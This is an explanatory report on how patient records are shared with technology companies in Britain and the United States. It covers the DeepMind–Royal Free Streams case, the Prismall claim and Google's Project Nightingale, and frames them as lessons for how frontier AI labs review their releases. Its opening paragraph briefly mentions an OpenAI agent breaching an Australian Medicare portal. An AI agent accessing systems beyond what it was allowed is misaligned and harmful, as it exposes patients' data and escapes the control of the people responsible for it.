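# Lessons from health data controversies for how frontier AI labs review and release their systems

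## Who must approve a company's use of patient records?

Hospitals share patients' records with technology companies for purposes such as storing the records, running software that warns clinicians when a patient is deteriorating, and building and testing AI models. Since 2015, several of these projects have gone ahead before anyone had settled whether they should. The best known began in 2015, when the Royal Free hospital trust in London agreed to share patients' records with DeepMind, Google's AI company. Later cases involve American hospital systems and clinical software that vendors sold before outsiders had tested it. Cases from 2026 involve OpenAI's health product for consumers and an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare portal.

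What checks would have prevented these problems, and can they also govern an AI system that has no single purpose? The answer matters most to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People can put a general-purpose model to many uses its developer did not specify, whereas a tool that reads mammograms has one job. Labs also run models inside the company for training, testing or staff use, before or without releasing them to the public, which is called internal deployment. A pre-deployment review is any check that someone must complete before a system is used or data is transferred. Health care has had such reviews for years, and the easiest way to understand them is to follow one patient's record.

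### A hospital record in Britain

For example, an English hospital stores a blood test result with the patient's name, NHS number and date of birth. A company wants a copy so it can build an app that alerts doctors to abnormal results.

The hospital is the data controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for it. (In general practice, each surgery is the controller of its own patients' records, as *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains.) If the company handles the blood test result only on the hospital's instructions, it is a data processor. The hospital is then responsible for the company's compliance as well as its own, according to *A guide to controllers and processors* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. A processor can make day-to-day technical decisions, but the ICO's *What are 'controllers'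 and 'processors'?* defines it as serving the controller's interests rather than its own. A company that starts using the blood test result for its own purposes becomes a controller too, and needs its own lawful ground for having it. NHS England's guidance *Artificial Intelligence*, last edited in May 2026, tells hospitals to make sure they are the controller, or a joint controller, in any contract with a technology provider. No outside body has to read that contract before the two parties sign it.

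Patient records in England are covered by both data protection law and the common law duty of confidence, which bars clinicians from disclosing what a patient has told them in confidence without consent or another legal justification. NHS England's *Consent and confidential patient information* warns that people often confuse the two because "consent" means something different in each. Under the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's data protection regulation, consent must be explicit and freely given. The ICO advises hospitals not to rely on it, since a patient who needs treatment can hardly refuse to have a record. Hospitals use other legal grounds instead, such as the provision of health care.

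Under the duty of confidence, by contrast, consent can be implied. Patients who accept treatment can reasonably expect the hospital to show their blood test results to the people treating them, so the care team may share the results unless the patient objects. For implied consent to apply, there should be "no surprises" for the patient about who receives the information, and the sharing must serve direct care, meaning care of that identified patient. Implied consent therefore does not cover training an algorithm, which uses the record to benefit other people later. It also does not cover testing an app that no clinician yet uses for treatment, which is why the National Data Guardian's letter *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016) rejected implied consent as the basis for that deal.

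Anonymous data would avoid the problem, but removing the name is often not enough to make a record anonymous. NHS England gives the example of a very young child with a rare disease in a known local area, whom a reader of the news might recognise. The company may also hold other data it could link to the record.

If the company needs identifiable records for research and cannot practicably ask every patient, it can seek "section 251 support", named after a section of the NHS Act 2006. The Confidentiality Advisory Group advises on whether the public interest justifies temporarily lifting the duty of confidence. According to the Health Research Authority's *What is confidential patient information and why is it used?*, the Authority itself decides on requests for research, the health secretary decides on those for other purposes, and NHS England decides when it is the one releasing the data.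 An approved applicant must still comply with data protection law, as the Health Research Authority points out, and the hospital can still refuse, because section 251 support gives nobody a right to its data.

According to NHS England, the data controller decides whether an application to the Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG) is necessary, and CAG's support staff will not make that decision for it. This is a weakness, because a hospital that wrongly believes it is providing direct care will not apply, and the panel best placed to correct the mistake will never hear of the project.

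The privacy impact assessment ought to expose such mistakes. This is a written analysis of a project's risks to the people whose data it uses, which the GDPR calls a data protection impact assessment. Under NHS England's guidance, a hospital is legally required to complete one before it introduces an AI technology, and its data protection officer and its Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for confidentiality, should take part in the decision. The hospital usually reviews its own assessment. The regulator, the ICO, gets involved only if the assessment finds a high risk that the hospital cannot reduce. The ICO says the hospital must then consult it before the processing can start. It replies within eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, and can issue a warning or ban the processing.

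That ban is the strongest power any of the British data authorities has to act in advance, and it depends on a hospital being candid about its own project. Otherwise the ICO acts afterwards, by investigating, reprimanding or fining. Since 5 February 2026 it can also make a controller or processor commission a third-party report under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions on new investigatory powers for Information Commissioner* (2026). Most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions took effect the same day, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). On 30 September 2026 a board-led Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, with the same role and powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO's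 *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026), published that November under the old initials, reported over 300 cases that year of health staff looking at records without authority.

None of this tests whether the app works, which is partly the job of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Software is a medical device if its maker means it for a medical use such as diagnosis or monitoring, so the manufacturer's declared "intended purpose" determines whether device law applies and how strictly. Makers must register a device with the MHRA before selling it in Britain, but the MHRA does not check the evidence itself. For the lowest-risk class the maker declares its own compliance, and for higher classes an approved private body checks the evidence. The MHRA can take an unsafe device off the market, but it does not decide whether the company should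 have had the blood test.

Two NHS clinical safety standards cover some of what device law does not. DCB0129 applies to the makers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that use them. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a maker must run a risk management process, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. The documentation includes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. NHS bodies need only "have regard to" the present versions. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with such standards and extended it to IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use those powers in future revisions. In 11 focus groups during 2025, makers, care providers and safety officers all said that AI governance was among the gaps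 and that the means of enforcing compliance were insufficient. A consultation on new versions closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

A company does not need the National Data Guardian's approval to use patient records. The government created the post in 2014 as an independent champion for patients on confidentiality, and a 2018 Act gave it the power to issue official guidance, as the Guardian's *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* explains. The Guardian cannot fine anyone or halt a project. This was deliberate, and Parallel Parliament's *Health and Social Care (National Data Guardian) Bill Debate* (2018) records an assurance that the bill was not intended to create another regulator. The Guardian can write letters, and people in government do read them. *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP* (2026) introduces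 a recent letter, sent to the health innovation minister in October 2026, about the Federated Data Platform, the NHS's system for connecting data across organisations.

Parts of this arrangement may soon change. The Health Bill was still before Parliament on 1 December 2026, according to PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026). It would combine each patient's information in a single record for direct care. It would also abolish NHS England and transfer its powers to the health department, as the Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?* explains. The government's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), says the bill would create no new legal route to the data for research or planning, so a company would still need to go through CAG or rely on another existing legal basis. But the bill would let ministers make regulations that lift the duty of confidence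 for processing within the new record. The National Data Guardian objects that this goes further than necessary, since implied consent already covers sharing for care. She would instead lift the duty only for putting information into the record and leave later use under the ordinary law, as quoted in written evidence to the bill committee from Eden Openly, a clinical education platform.

### The same record in the United States

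The main American law on the use of patient records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. It applies to "covered entities", which are health insurers, claims clearing houses and most health care providers, and to "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. A hospital can use a patient's blood test results for treatment, billing and its own operations without asking the patient. HIPAA also lets the hospital share the results with a contractor for those purposes if the two sign a business associate agreement.

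The hospital does not have to tell the patient about that contract, and no agency reviews it beforehand. When Google's work for the hospital system Ascension drew a federal inquiry, Relias Media, a publisher for health care professionals, asked lawyers what such agreements allow. Matthew Fisher said HIPAA permits many uses that patients never learn of. He added that contracts often give the hospital a right to audit its contractor, but that his contractor clients say hospitals never do. Elizabeth Litten said the agreements do not allow a company to use one hospital's records to develop services it will sell to others. This limit is much like the British distinction between a processor and a controller, and it is just as hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has crossed it.

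Under separate rules for research, a researcher who wants identifiable records needs each patient's written authorization or a waiver, typically from an institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on human subjects. To qualify for a waiver, the research must pose minimal risk to privacy and be impracticable without the waiver, a test that resembles CAG's. These boards are mostly local and review only what someone submits as research. If a hospital classes the same analysis as quality improvement, which HIPAA treats as part of ordinary operations, or removes the identifiers first, the board may have nothing to review.

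The health department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces HIPAA. It investigates complaints and breaches, imposes penalties and publishes guidance, but it does not approve projects in advance. It also does not judge whether software works. The Food and Drug Administration does that if the software counts as a medical device.

### Records that people hand over themselves

Whether HIPAA protects health data depends on who holds it. HIPAA protects a blood test result on a hospital's server, but not the copy a patient pastes into a chatbot. The patient is not a covered entity, and the company that runs the chatbot is not a business associate because it is working for the patient rather than the hospital.

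The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) treats an app maker as a business associate if a hospital hires it to build its patient portal, but not if consumers download the app for their own use, even on a doctor's recommendation, as Ropes & Gray's *Health Apps and HIPAA* (2016) reports. Connecting the app to the hospital's records at the patient's request makes no difference, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The hospital may not refuse to send the records because the app will share them for research or store them unencrypted, according to answers published by OCR (2019). Patients have a right to their own data, which includes sending it somewhere with weaker rules. HHS lists this guidance on its page for app developers.

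Companies outside HIPAA are governed mostly by consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as promising to keep health data private and then selling it. Its Health Breach Notification Rule, amended in 2024 to clarify its coverage of health apps, requires these companies to tell people about breaches, including disclosures those people did not authorize. The FTC cannot make a health chatbot pass a review before launch, and it has less basis for acting against a company whose privacy policy is both honest and permissive. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023, for example, requires consent for collecting health data beyond what a requested service needs. The rules overlap enough that the FTC, with OCR and other agencies, built an interactive tool to help developers find out which ones apply to them, according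 to JD Supra.

Britain does not have the same gap, because the UK GDPR covers companies that process personal data whether or not a hospital is involved. Under it, a chatbot company is a controller in its own right. But the company can use the user's explicit consent as its legal ground for processing the data, so much of the protection can depend on a user clicking to agree.

### Three kinds of failure

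Projects that use patient data go wrong in three ways. Some transfer data that should not have been shared, either because there was no valid legal ground or because the company took more than it needed. Some fail to tell patients, who then learn from a newspaper what their hospital agreed to. In others, clinicians or patients rely on the product before anyone has shown that it works.

Permission to share data, notice to patients and the safety of the resulting product need separate checks, because a check for one will not catch problems with the others. Patients may be appalled to discover a hospital's contract with its processor, even if the contract is sound. An algorithm trained on records that every committee approved can still miss the sickest people. The protections are also uneven. CAG and the review boards consider whether data should move, and device law covers safety and performance,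 but patients are often told only through a privacy notice on a website or a poster in a waiting room.

Nearly all of these checks also depend on a stated purpose. Implied consent applies only to direct care, a data processor needs instructions, and a medical device is regulated according to its intended purpose. Under NHS England's guidance, hospitals should define the purpose before processing data. If the purpose changes, they should find a new legal basis, update the impact assessment and inform the people affected. This is workable for an app that flags abnormal blood tests, but is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may explain a blood test to one user and draft a tenancy agreement for the next without its developer having chosen either task. Frontier labs' published safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and the results that would delay or stop a release,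 mostly start from dangerous capabilities rather than declared uses.

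## What went wrong between DeepMind and the Royal Free hospital trust?

In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients so that the two could test a kidney app. The UK Information Commissioner's Office ruled in 2017 that the trust had lacked a proper legal basis for sharing the records and had not told patients enough about it. No regulator or auditor found that DeepMind had used the records for anything but the app. Later arguments have mostly been about whether testing an app counts as caring for patients, and whether DeepMind should have shared the blame.

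### The app and the agreement

In July 2015, clinicians from the trust approached DeepMind about developing software using patient data. DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before, had never provided health care services, according to *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017). Julia Powles, then a legal researcher at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson, then a journalist at The Economist, wrote this detailed and very critical history of the deal's first year.

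The software became Streams, a phone app that warns doctors and nurses when a patient may have acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function linked to about 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. Hospitals look for it with a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. In June 2014 NHS England recommended that hospitals adopt a standard formula, which compares a new creatinine result with the patient's earlier ones and raises an alert if the change is worrying. Streams applied that formula and sent clinicians the alert with the patient's past results and medical history. Streams used no machine learning. Royal Free London described the formula as "a simple decision tree" that the whole NHS uses.

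The trust signed an eight-page information sharing agreement with Google UK Limited on 29 September 2015. Kidney alerts were only one of its listed purposes. DeepMind could also build tools for "real time clinical analytics, detection, diagnosis and decision support" across many illnesses and organs, and a platform called Patient Rescue that would offer analytics to NHS hospitals as a service. Powles and Hodson point out that these terms seemed to allow DeepMind to work on any disease and did not rule out using AI on the records.

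The data, like the purposes, were broad. DeepMind received the result of every blood test at the trust over the previous five years, along with patients' personal details, their diagnoses and procedures, and records of admissions, discharges and transfers going back to 2010. Some of these patients had never had a creatinine test, and some had died. The trust also passed on results of blood tests ordered by GPs, although the published agreement did not mention them. The National Data Guardian planned to ask whether the trust had made proper arrangements with the GPs, who were the data controllers for those results.

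On 18 November 2015 the trust began sending the records to servers in a data centre that Google had hired on DeepMind's behalf. The only outside check before then was a self-assessment form about computer security. NHS Digital, the body that ran the health service's data systems, did not review the form until December, and had no remit to ask whether the trust should have sent the records. Neither party had consulted the ICO, the MHRA or the Confidentiality Advisory Group about the transfer. The trust did write a privacy impact assessment, but Powles and Hodson found that it started this on 8 October, after signing the agreement, and that the document did not discuss the historical records or the patients who would never have the relevant blood test.

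### What the public heard

DeepMind announced the project on 24 February 2016. It described an app for kidney injury but did not mention how many patient records it held or what they contained. Patients could not find this out until 29 April, when New Scientist published an investigation, seven months after the trust had signed the agreement.

Google replied that it would not use the full scope of the agreement because DeepMind was only building a kidney app, and the trust issued a similar statement on 4 May. The trust also pointed out that patients could opt out, though it had not made this clear before the story broke. Powles and Hodson contrast this with Connecting Care, a 2015 project in the Bristol area to link patients' records across care providers. Its organisers wrote to everyone in the community beforehand to explain who would be involved and how to opt out, which shows that it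 was feasible at the time to tell a whole population about a data project.

In June 2016 a freedom of information request uncovered a second document, a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding about a broad partnership, which the trust and DeepMind had signed on 28 January. They planned to discuss tools for predicting deaths and readmissions, managing beds, sending messages between junior doctors and reading babies' heart traces during labour. The trust hoped for "reputational gain" from working with such a prominent partner. DeepMind wanted a place to test products, and data for machine learning research.

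DeepMind can fairly answer the charge that it hid these ambitions by pointing to the February launch, where its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman told reporters that the company hoped to work on other conditions, such as sepsis, and might use AI later. But the purpose of processing has legal effect, unlike a hope expressed to reporters. When people asked DeepMind why it held the records, it consistently gave kidney injury as the reason (Powles and Hodson, 2018, *Response to DeepMind*), although the agreement allowed much broader uses.

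Whether the wide wording was dangerous depends on the rest of the agreement. DeepMind notes that it also had to follow the trust's instructions, keep the data within the European Economic Area and limit access to staff whom it or Google UK appointed. The trust had the right to audit DeepMind's premises. On this view, the trust could have stopped any new use by not asking for it. This gave some protection, but it relied on the trust to notice and object, and the trust itself wanted the wider partnership.

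On 10 November 2016, about halfway through the agreement's two-year term, the trust and DeepMind replaced it with two longer contracts, which they published. The new contracts, part of a five-year partnership, expressly restricted DeepMind from combining the records with other data or disclosing them, and set out how the data would move. According to the campaign group medConfidential, the data DeepMind was processing did not change. A month earlier the National Data Guardian had made a more drastic suggestion, that the trust consider taking its records back until clinicians were using the app, and suspend the monthly updates.

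### The ICO's findings

Clinicians began using Streams in January 2017. On 3 July the ICO announced in *Royal Free* (2017) that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998, the law in force before the GDPR. The ICO's letter to the trust identified breaches of four of the Act's eight principles. Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) sets out these breaches with quotations.

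**Fair and lawful processing (Principle 1).** The trust had not given patients "an appropriate level of transparency" about the use of their data, and it had not met any of the legal conditions for processing it. Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* reports the ICO's example of someone who had visited the emergency department in the past five years and would not have expected a third party to access their record to test a new mobile app.

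**No more data than necessary (Principle 3).** The ICO was not persuaded that the trust needed to disclose 1.6 million records to test an app. Mishcon de Reya found this part of the ruling interesting because the Act did not define "excessive", which could have meant too much information about each patient or too many patients. The ICO objected to the total number of records.

**Patients' rights (Principle 6).** Section 10 of the Act gave people a right to object to the processing of their data, but patients who did not know about the project could not exercise that right.

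Under Principle 7, the Act required a controller to have a written contract with any processor. The trust had one with DeepMind, but the ICO concluded that the contract did not do enough to ensure that DeepMind would process "only the minimal possible data" and only for limited purposes.

In the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, also criticised the trust for carrying out its privacy impact assessment only after DeepMind already had the data. DeepMind had argued that an assessment can reasonably follow a contract, since the parties do not know what to assess until they have settled the terms. This may explain why the trust began the assessment after signing the contract, but not why it transferred the records before the assessment was finished.

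The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking, which is a formal promise rather than a statutory penalty. The trust had to:

- establish a legal basis for the project and any future trials;
- explain how it would meet its duty of confidence in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment that included steps to inform patients;
- commission an audit and share the results with the ICO.

It could continue to use Streams in the meantime.

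Some lawyers had expected a fine. Mishcon de Reya, which later represented patients in a claim against Google, thought that breaches on this scale deserved a fine close to the £500,000 maximum. But according to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, the ICO could fine an organisation only if the breach was likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress", and it was hard to see how the trust's failure met that test. The records had stayed on secure servers, and nobody had shown that a patient had come to harm. The law was poorly suited to this case because it measured seriousness by harm to individuals, and the trust had failed each of 1.6 million people only slightly.

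### Why the trust and not DeepMind?

The ICO made no finding against DeepMind. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, only a controller had to comply with the data protection principles, and Denham's letter described the trust as the controller and DeepMind as its processor. DeepMind (2017) emphasised this in its response to the ruling. Since May 2018, the GDPR has given processors some legal duties of their own.

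A&O Shearman went further and called DeepMind's involvement "a red herring", because the trust would still have needed to tell patients and find a legal basis if it had built and tested Streams itself. That is true of most of the ICO's findings, but a hospital working alone would not have needed a contract with a processor or had to explain to patients why a Google subsidiary held their records. The story made the news because Google's subsidiary held them.

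Powles and Hodson argued that DeepMind was probably a joint controller, because the trust could not have analysed the data itself and DeepMind seemed to have broad discretion over how to store, structure and use them. They compared the arrangement to an example in the ICO's guidance, in which a car rental company hires a tracking firm to recover its vehicles. The rental company sets the overall aim, but the tracking firm uses its own secret methods to decide what to collect and how to analyse it, so the ICO does not regard it as just a processor. The Guardian's advisers also thought parts of the 2015 agreement read like a contract between two controllers.

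DeepMind replied that its discretion covered only technical matters, which a processor may decide. It listed decisions that the ICO's guidance reserves for controllers, such as what data to collect, about whom, and how long to keep it, and said the trust had made them all. Powles and Hodson answered that the ICO had accepted DeepMind's description of itself without giving any evidence for it.

DeepMind has the stronger side of this argument about Streams, because nobody has produced an example of a purpose that it chose for itself. The tracking firm in the ICO's example decided what data to collect, whereas consultants at the Royal Free specified what DeepMind would receive. The outcome is still uncomfortable, because the law required nearly all the caution to come from the hospital, even though DeepMind had the technical expertise, designed the system, helped to draft the agreement and had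 its own commercial reasons for wanting the partnership.

### Did the app need everyone's records?

On 15 May 2017 Dominic King, the clinical lead of DeepMind's health team, and five colleagues and advisers sent a complaint with 47 objections to the journal that had published Powles and Hodson's article. The first 37 objections were about alleged factual errors or claims without evidence, and the other ten were about alleged breaches of the journal's guidelines. One of those ten was that only 28 of the article's 102 references were academic. The editor, Kun, printed the complaint in full in April 2018, alongside a reply from Powles and Hodson. In *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018), he defended the decision to publish the article, which had passed peer review.

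Many of the points that DeepMind labelled "factually incorrect" are disagreements about interpretation. The most substantial is about why Streams needed records of people who had no kidney problem. DeepMind argued that a hospital cannot predict which patients will develop one, since it can happen to a healthy 25-year-old with appendicitis or an 80-year-old with a broken hip, and that the doctor needs the patient's history immediately when an alert arrives. Consultant kidney specialists had therefore told DeepMind to process five years of data for all patients. DeepMind compared Streams to the commercial software that GP surgeries use to store the records of all their patients, including those who are well.

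Powles and Hodson had suggested that Streams could fetch a patient's history only once that patient had the relevant blood test. DeepMind responded that this would not be clinically safe. The trust had given the Guardian a more practical reason, that existing NHS systems could not supply the data in a way that would make the app work. Powles and Hodson replied that DeepMind's reasoning would let an app developer hold the records of the entire NHS, since any patient in the country might someday arrive at the Royal Free with failing kidneys.

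They also argued, less convincingly, that as many as five-sixths of patients had no care relationship that could justify the transfer, because the trust had said that kidney injury affects more than one in six inpatients. But an alert system for kidney injury also has to check patients who turn out not to have it. They acknowledged that the proportion was very unclear.

DeepMind's case for a full history is plausible for an app in daily use, but Streams was not in daily use for its first fourteen months. By July 2016 the trust had tested a prototype in three short sessions totalling 13 days. DeepMind said it had developed the product with simulated data, so Powles and Hodson asked what the real records had been for between November 2015 and January 2017. The trust's main justification, given in its *Request for information* (2016), was that missing history could cause avoidable harm "once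 Streams is fully deployed". That is a reason to transfer the records shortly before deployment, but not a year earlier.

In its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019), the ICO was more sympathetic. It accepted that the trust had considered necessity and proportionality, and that clinical testing had required large volumes of data to keep patients safe. This is hard to reconcile with the ICO's 2017 view unless the earlier finding was about justification. The trust had not shown in advance why it needed 1.6 million records, though it may have had a good reason all along.

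### Can testing an app count as care?

The trust based its legal case on implied consent for direct care. In July 2016 its medical director, Stephen Powis, wrote to the Guardian that clinicians would use Streams while treating individual patients, which made it very different from software that looks for trends across a population. The trust and DeepMind also planned research into new algorithms, but they had applied separately for ethical approval, and the research would use anonymised or pseudonymised data.

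DeepMind knew how to get approval for a research project. In the same month that the Royal Free's clinicians approached it, an eye specialist from Moorfields Eye Hospital proposed a project on detecting eye disease. Moorfields supplied a million anonymised scans, and the partners obtained research approvals and published a protocol. Powles and Hodson had far fewer complaints about how the partners set up that project. The AI research went through more outside review than the Royal Free app, which didn't use AI, because the trust had classified the app as patient care.

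Powis also confirmed in his letter that Streams was "not currently in use" and that clinicians would not rely on it until the trust had finished its safety checks, which undermined this classification. For this reason, the National Data Guardian, Dame Fiona Caldicott, rejected implied consent as the basis for the deal. She told the trust this in a February 2017 letter that was leaked to Sky News in May, as Royal Free London (2017) acknowledged. She wrote that any contribution Streams had made to care during testing was "limited and secondary to the purpose of the data transfer". The ICO reached the same conclusion in July.

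The trust was in a difficult position, however. Powis pointed out that NHS safety rules required it to test a new system on live data before clinicians could depend on it. If testing was neither care nor, as DeepMind maintained, research, then implied consent did not cover it and the usual application for research approval did not obviously fit. Even Denham wrote in *Common law duty of confidentiality* (2018) that she was not aware of any guidance on how to respect confidentiality when introducing a technology like Streams. This does not excuse the trust for failing to ask, because the ICO and the Confidentiality Advisory Group both existed in 2015 and, if it was unsure of its legal ground, it could have called either of them before sending the data.

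DeepMind's arguments added to the confusion. In its complaint, it responded to the charge that it should have registered Streams with the MHRA before the first tests by saying that the tests had not used a device for a medical purpose. In the same complaint, it insisted that Streams could "only be described as a tool for 'direct patient care'". Both statements might be defensible because device law and confidentiality law use different definitions, but a patient could reasonably ask how the trust was using Streams to care for them if it did not yet have a medical purpose.

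The trust commissioned the audit that the ICO had required from the law firm Linklaters and published it in June 2018. Linklaters concluded that the trust's use of Streams was lawful (Linklaters, *Digital health and medical confidentiality*, 2018) and that DeepMind used patient information only to provide the app. Its recommendations for DeepMind were minor. King's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (2018) lists three, including that the trust terminate the 2016 memorandum and that DeepMind be required to warn the trust if it thought an instruction broke the law.

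Linklaters' reasoning about confidentiality was more controversial than its conclusion. It argued that a disclosure breaches the duty of confidence only if it would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. For this it relied mainly on *Source Informatics*, a 2000 case about whether pharmacists could pass anonymised prescription data to a company. It also argued that testing the app was part of direct care, because the trust's only aim was eventually to treat patients with it. Finally, it argued that a disclosure had to cause some detriment to be a breach.

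At Denham's request, the National Data Guardian (2018) responded in August and rejected almost all of this. She said that *Source Informatics* concerned anonymised information, while the Royal Free's records were identifiable, and that it was decided before the Human Rights Act came into force. Since then, judges had increasingly asked what a patient could reasonably expect. She cited *Campbell v MGN*, a House of Lords case about Naomi Campbell's treatment for drug addiction, in which Lord Hope said that a court must put itself in the shoes of a reasonable person who needs the treatment. Professional guidance for doctors took the same approach. On detriment, she said that interference with a patient's reasonable expectation of privacy was enough.

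She also held to her view of testing, which she thought should be considered separately from the use of a finished system. Even for a finished system, she doubted that it was proportionate to process so much information about so many people for the benefit of relatively few patients. She suggested that Streams might resemble "risk stratification", in which the NHS searches a population's records for people likely to become ill. Confidentiality rules generally do not treat that as direct care.

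The choice of test would decide many cases like this one. A clinician who wants a better kidney alert will rarely have a troubled conscience about sharing the data it needs, but most patients do not expect an AI company to receive five years of their blood tests unless someone tells them. Unlike Linklaters' approach, the Guardian's gives a hospital an incentive to inform patients, because doing so can change the answer. She recommended that hospitals make more effort to inform patients the more surprising the use is.

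In its 2019 update, the ICO sided with the National Data Guardian and called the conscience test "inconsistent with current accepted thinking". Neither could settle the matter, because the duty of confidence is common law and only courts can rule on it. The ICO did close its own case, however. The trust had completed everything it had promised, and the ICO had no outstanding concerns about the trust's use of Streams at the time.

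### Google takes over Streams

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that its Streams app and the team behind it would move to Google Health, a new unit of its parent company. The ICO reminded hospitals that they would need new legal documents and would have to check for themselves that the data were safe, rather than rely on the contract. In September 2019 the trust replaced its agreements with DeepMind and continued with Google Health UK.

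DeepMind had repeatedly promised that patients' data would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". There is no evidence that Google linked the data to users' accounts. But the app was now a Google product, so the promise no longer meant what many patients would have taken it to mean in 2016. Powles and Hodson had warned that the 2015 agreement did little to make such assurances legally binding. The 2016 contracts did more, but no contract could guarantee that DeepMind would remain separate from its parent company.

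Google announced in August 2021 that it was shutting Streams down.

### The patients' claim

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google UK and DeepMind on behalf of himself and about 1.6 million others. He used a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone with "the same interest" and the others do not have to sign up. This suits cases where many people have each suffered a small wrong that hardly anyone would sue over alone.

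The Supreme Court had already made such actions very difficult under data protection law in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a claim about the tracking of iPhone users. Prismall therefore sued for misuse of private information, a separate legal wrong for which a court can award damages for the loss of control over information alone. *Prismall in the Court of Appeal*, a post on the information law barristers' blog Panopticon, called the case the leading attempt to get around *Lloyd*.

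The claim failed because of the people with the weakest cases. To share the same interest, every member of the group needed a realistic prospect of success on the facts they all had in common. The judge therefore had to imagine the "lowest common denominator" claimant, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) explains. This might be someone who visited the hospital once about something trivial and whose record contained almost nothing else. If that person would lose, the whole claim would fail. *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (Evans, 2024) describes this as "one out all out".

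Prismall could not solve this by pointing to patients with more sensitive records. Details of a patient's HIV test or abortion would strengthen that patient's case, but they would also show that the claimants did not share the same interest. Members of a larger and more varied group have less in common, so the breadth of the transfer weakened the patients' collective claim.

Mrs Justice Heather Williams struck out the claim in May 2023, before trial. The Court of Appeal upheld her decision in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* on 11 December 2024. Neither court decided whether Google and DeepMind had been entitled to the records, or whether the law should judge confidentiality by the clinician's conscience or the patient's expectations.

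5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) concludes that the judgment probably marks the end of representative claims of this kind. Hausfeld's *Prismall v Google* argues that the government should consider extending the more flexible procedure that already exists for competition claims to data protection cases. Without such a change, patients whose hospital shares their records unlawfully can still sue, but they would have to find out about the sharing and come forward individually.

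## How did companies in the United States obtain and use health data?

American hospitals have more freedom to share records than the Royal Free had. HIPAA lets them share records for their own operations as well as for treatment, so an American hospital testing an app would not have to argue that testing is care. Google obtained millions of patients' records from American hospitals on terms that HIPAA appears to allow, but there was still an outcry. HIPAA does not cover most health apps, and several got into trouble for promising users privacy and then sending their data to advertisers.

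### Project Nightingale

In 2018 Ascension, a Catholic non-profit that runs the second-largest health system in the United States, began giving Google its patients' records. The public found out in November 2019, when the Wall Street Journal reported on the work, which Google had code-named Project Nightingale. The records came from 21 states and included names, dates of birth, lab results and diagnoses, according to Healthcare Dive (2019). The companies had told neither the patients nor their doctors. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Senators Demand Answers from Ascension About Project Nightingale*, the newspaper's source was a whistleblower at Google, who said more than 150 employees there could see the data.

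It is still unclear how many patients this affected. Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal investigators probe Ascension Google project* reports an estimate that Google would gather data on 50 million people, while The HIPAA Journal says only that Ascension has more than 10 million patients. Senators Bill Cassidy, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal later asked Ascension for the number, because Google's reply to an earlier letter had not answered all their questions.

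In Nightingale, Google was mainly moving the health system Ascension's data to its own cloud service and building a search tool that would let doctors and nurses see a patient's history from several record systems in one place. A working version of the tool needed identifiable records because clinicians have to know whose history they are viewing. In that respect, Nightingale was more like Streams than a research project. Google's deal with Mayo Clinic, announced two months earlier, was more cautious. Mayo kept control over access to its patients' data and removed identifiers before sharing it, and in return Google would do research and create products.

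Google and Ascension said they had signed a business associate agreement and that the work complied with HIPAA. Google's cloud president, Tariq Shaukat, called the work "similar to the work we do with dozens of other healthcare providers". Google also promised in a blog post, quoted in Merrill Foto News' *"Project Nightingale" now facing federal inquiry*, that patient data "cannot and will not be combined with any Google consumer data". Google told the senators that it gave staff access according to their roles and did not use the records for targeted advertising.

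Much of this defence is convincing. Hospitals routinely pay outside companies to store and process records, and patients rarely hear which companies. A team of 150 may not be excessive for moving the data of 2,600 hospitals and clinics. The Journal might not have covered the project if Ascension had hired a less famous contractor.

Elizabeth Litten pointed out that a business associate is not allowed to use one hospital's records to develop services for others. Healthcare Dive reported that Google was using Ascension's data to develop new product lines. Weeks earlier, the head of Google's health division, David Feinberg, had said it was working on a search tool to build into health providers' record systems. Google said it used the data only for the services in its agreement with Ascension. Both accounts could be true if Google built the tool for Ascension first and sold other hospitals a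 version built without Ascension's records. Checking this would have required access to the contract and to Google's systems.

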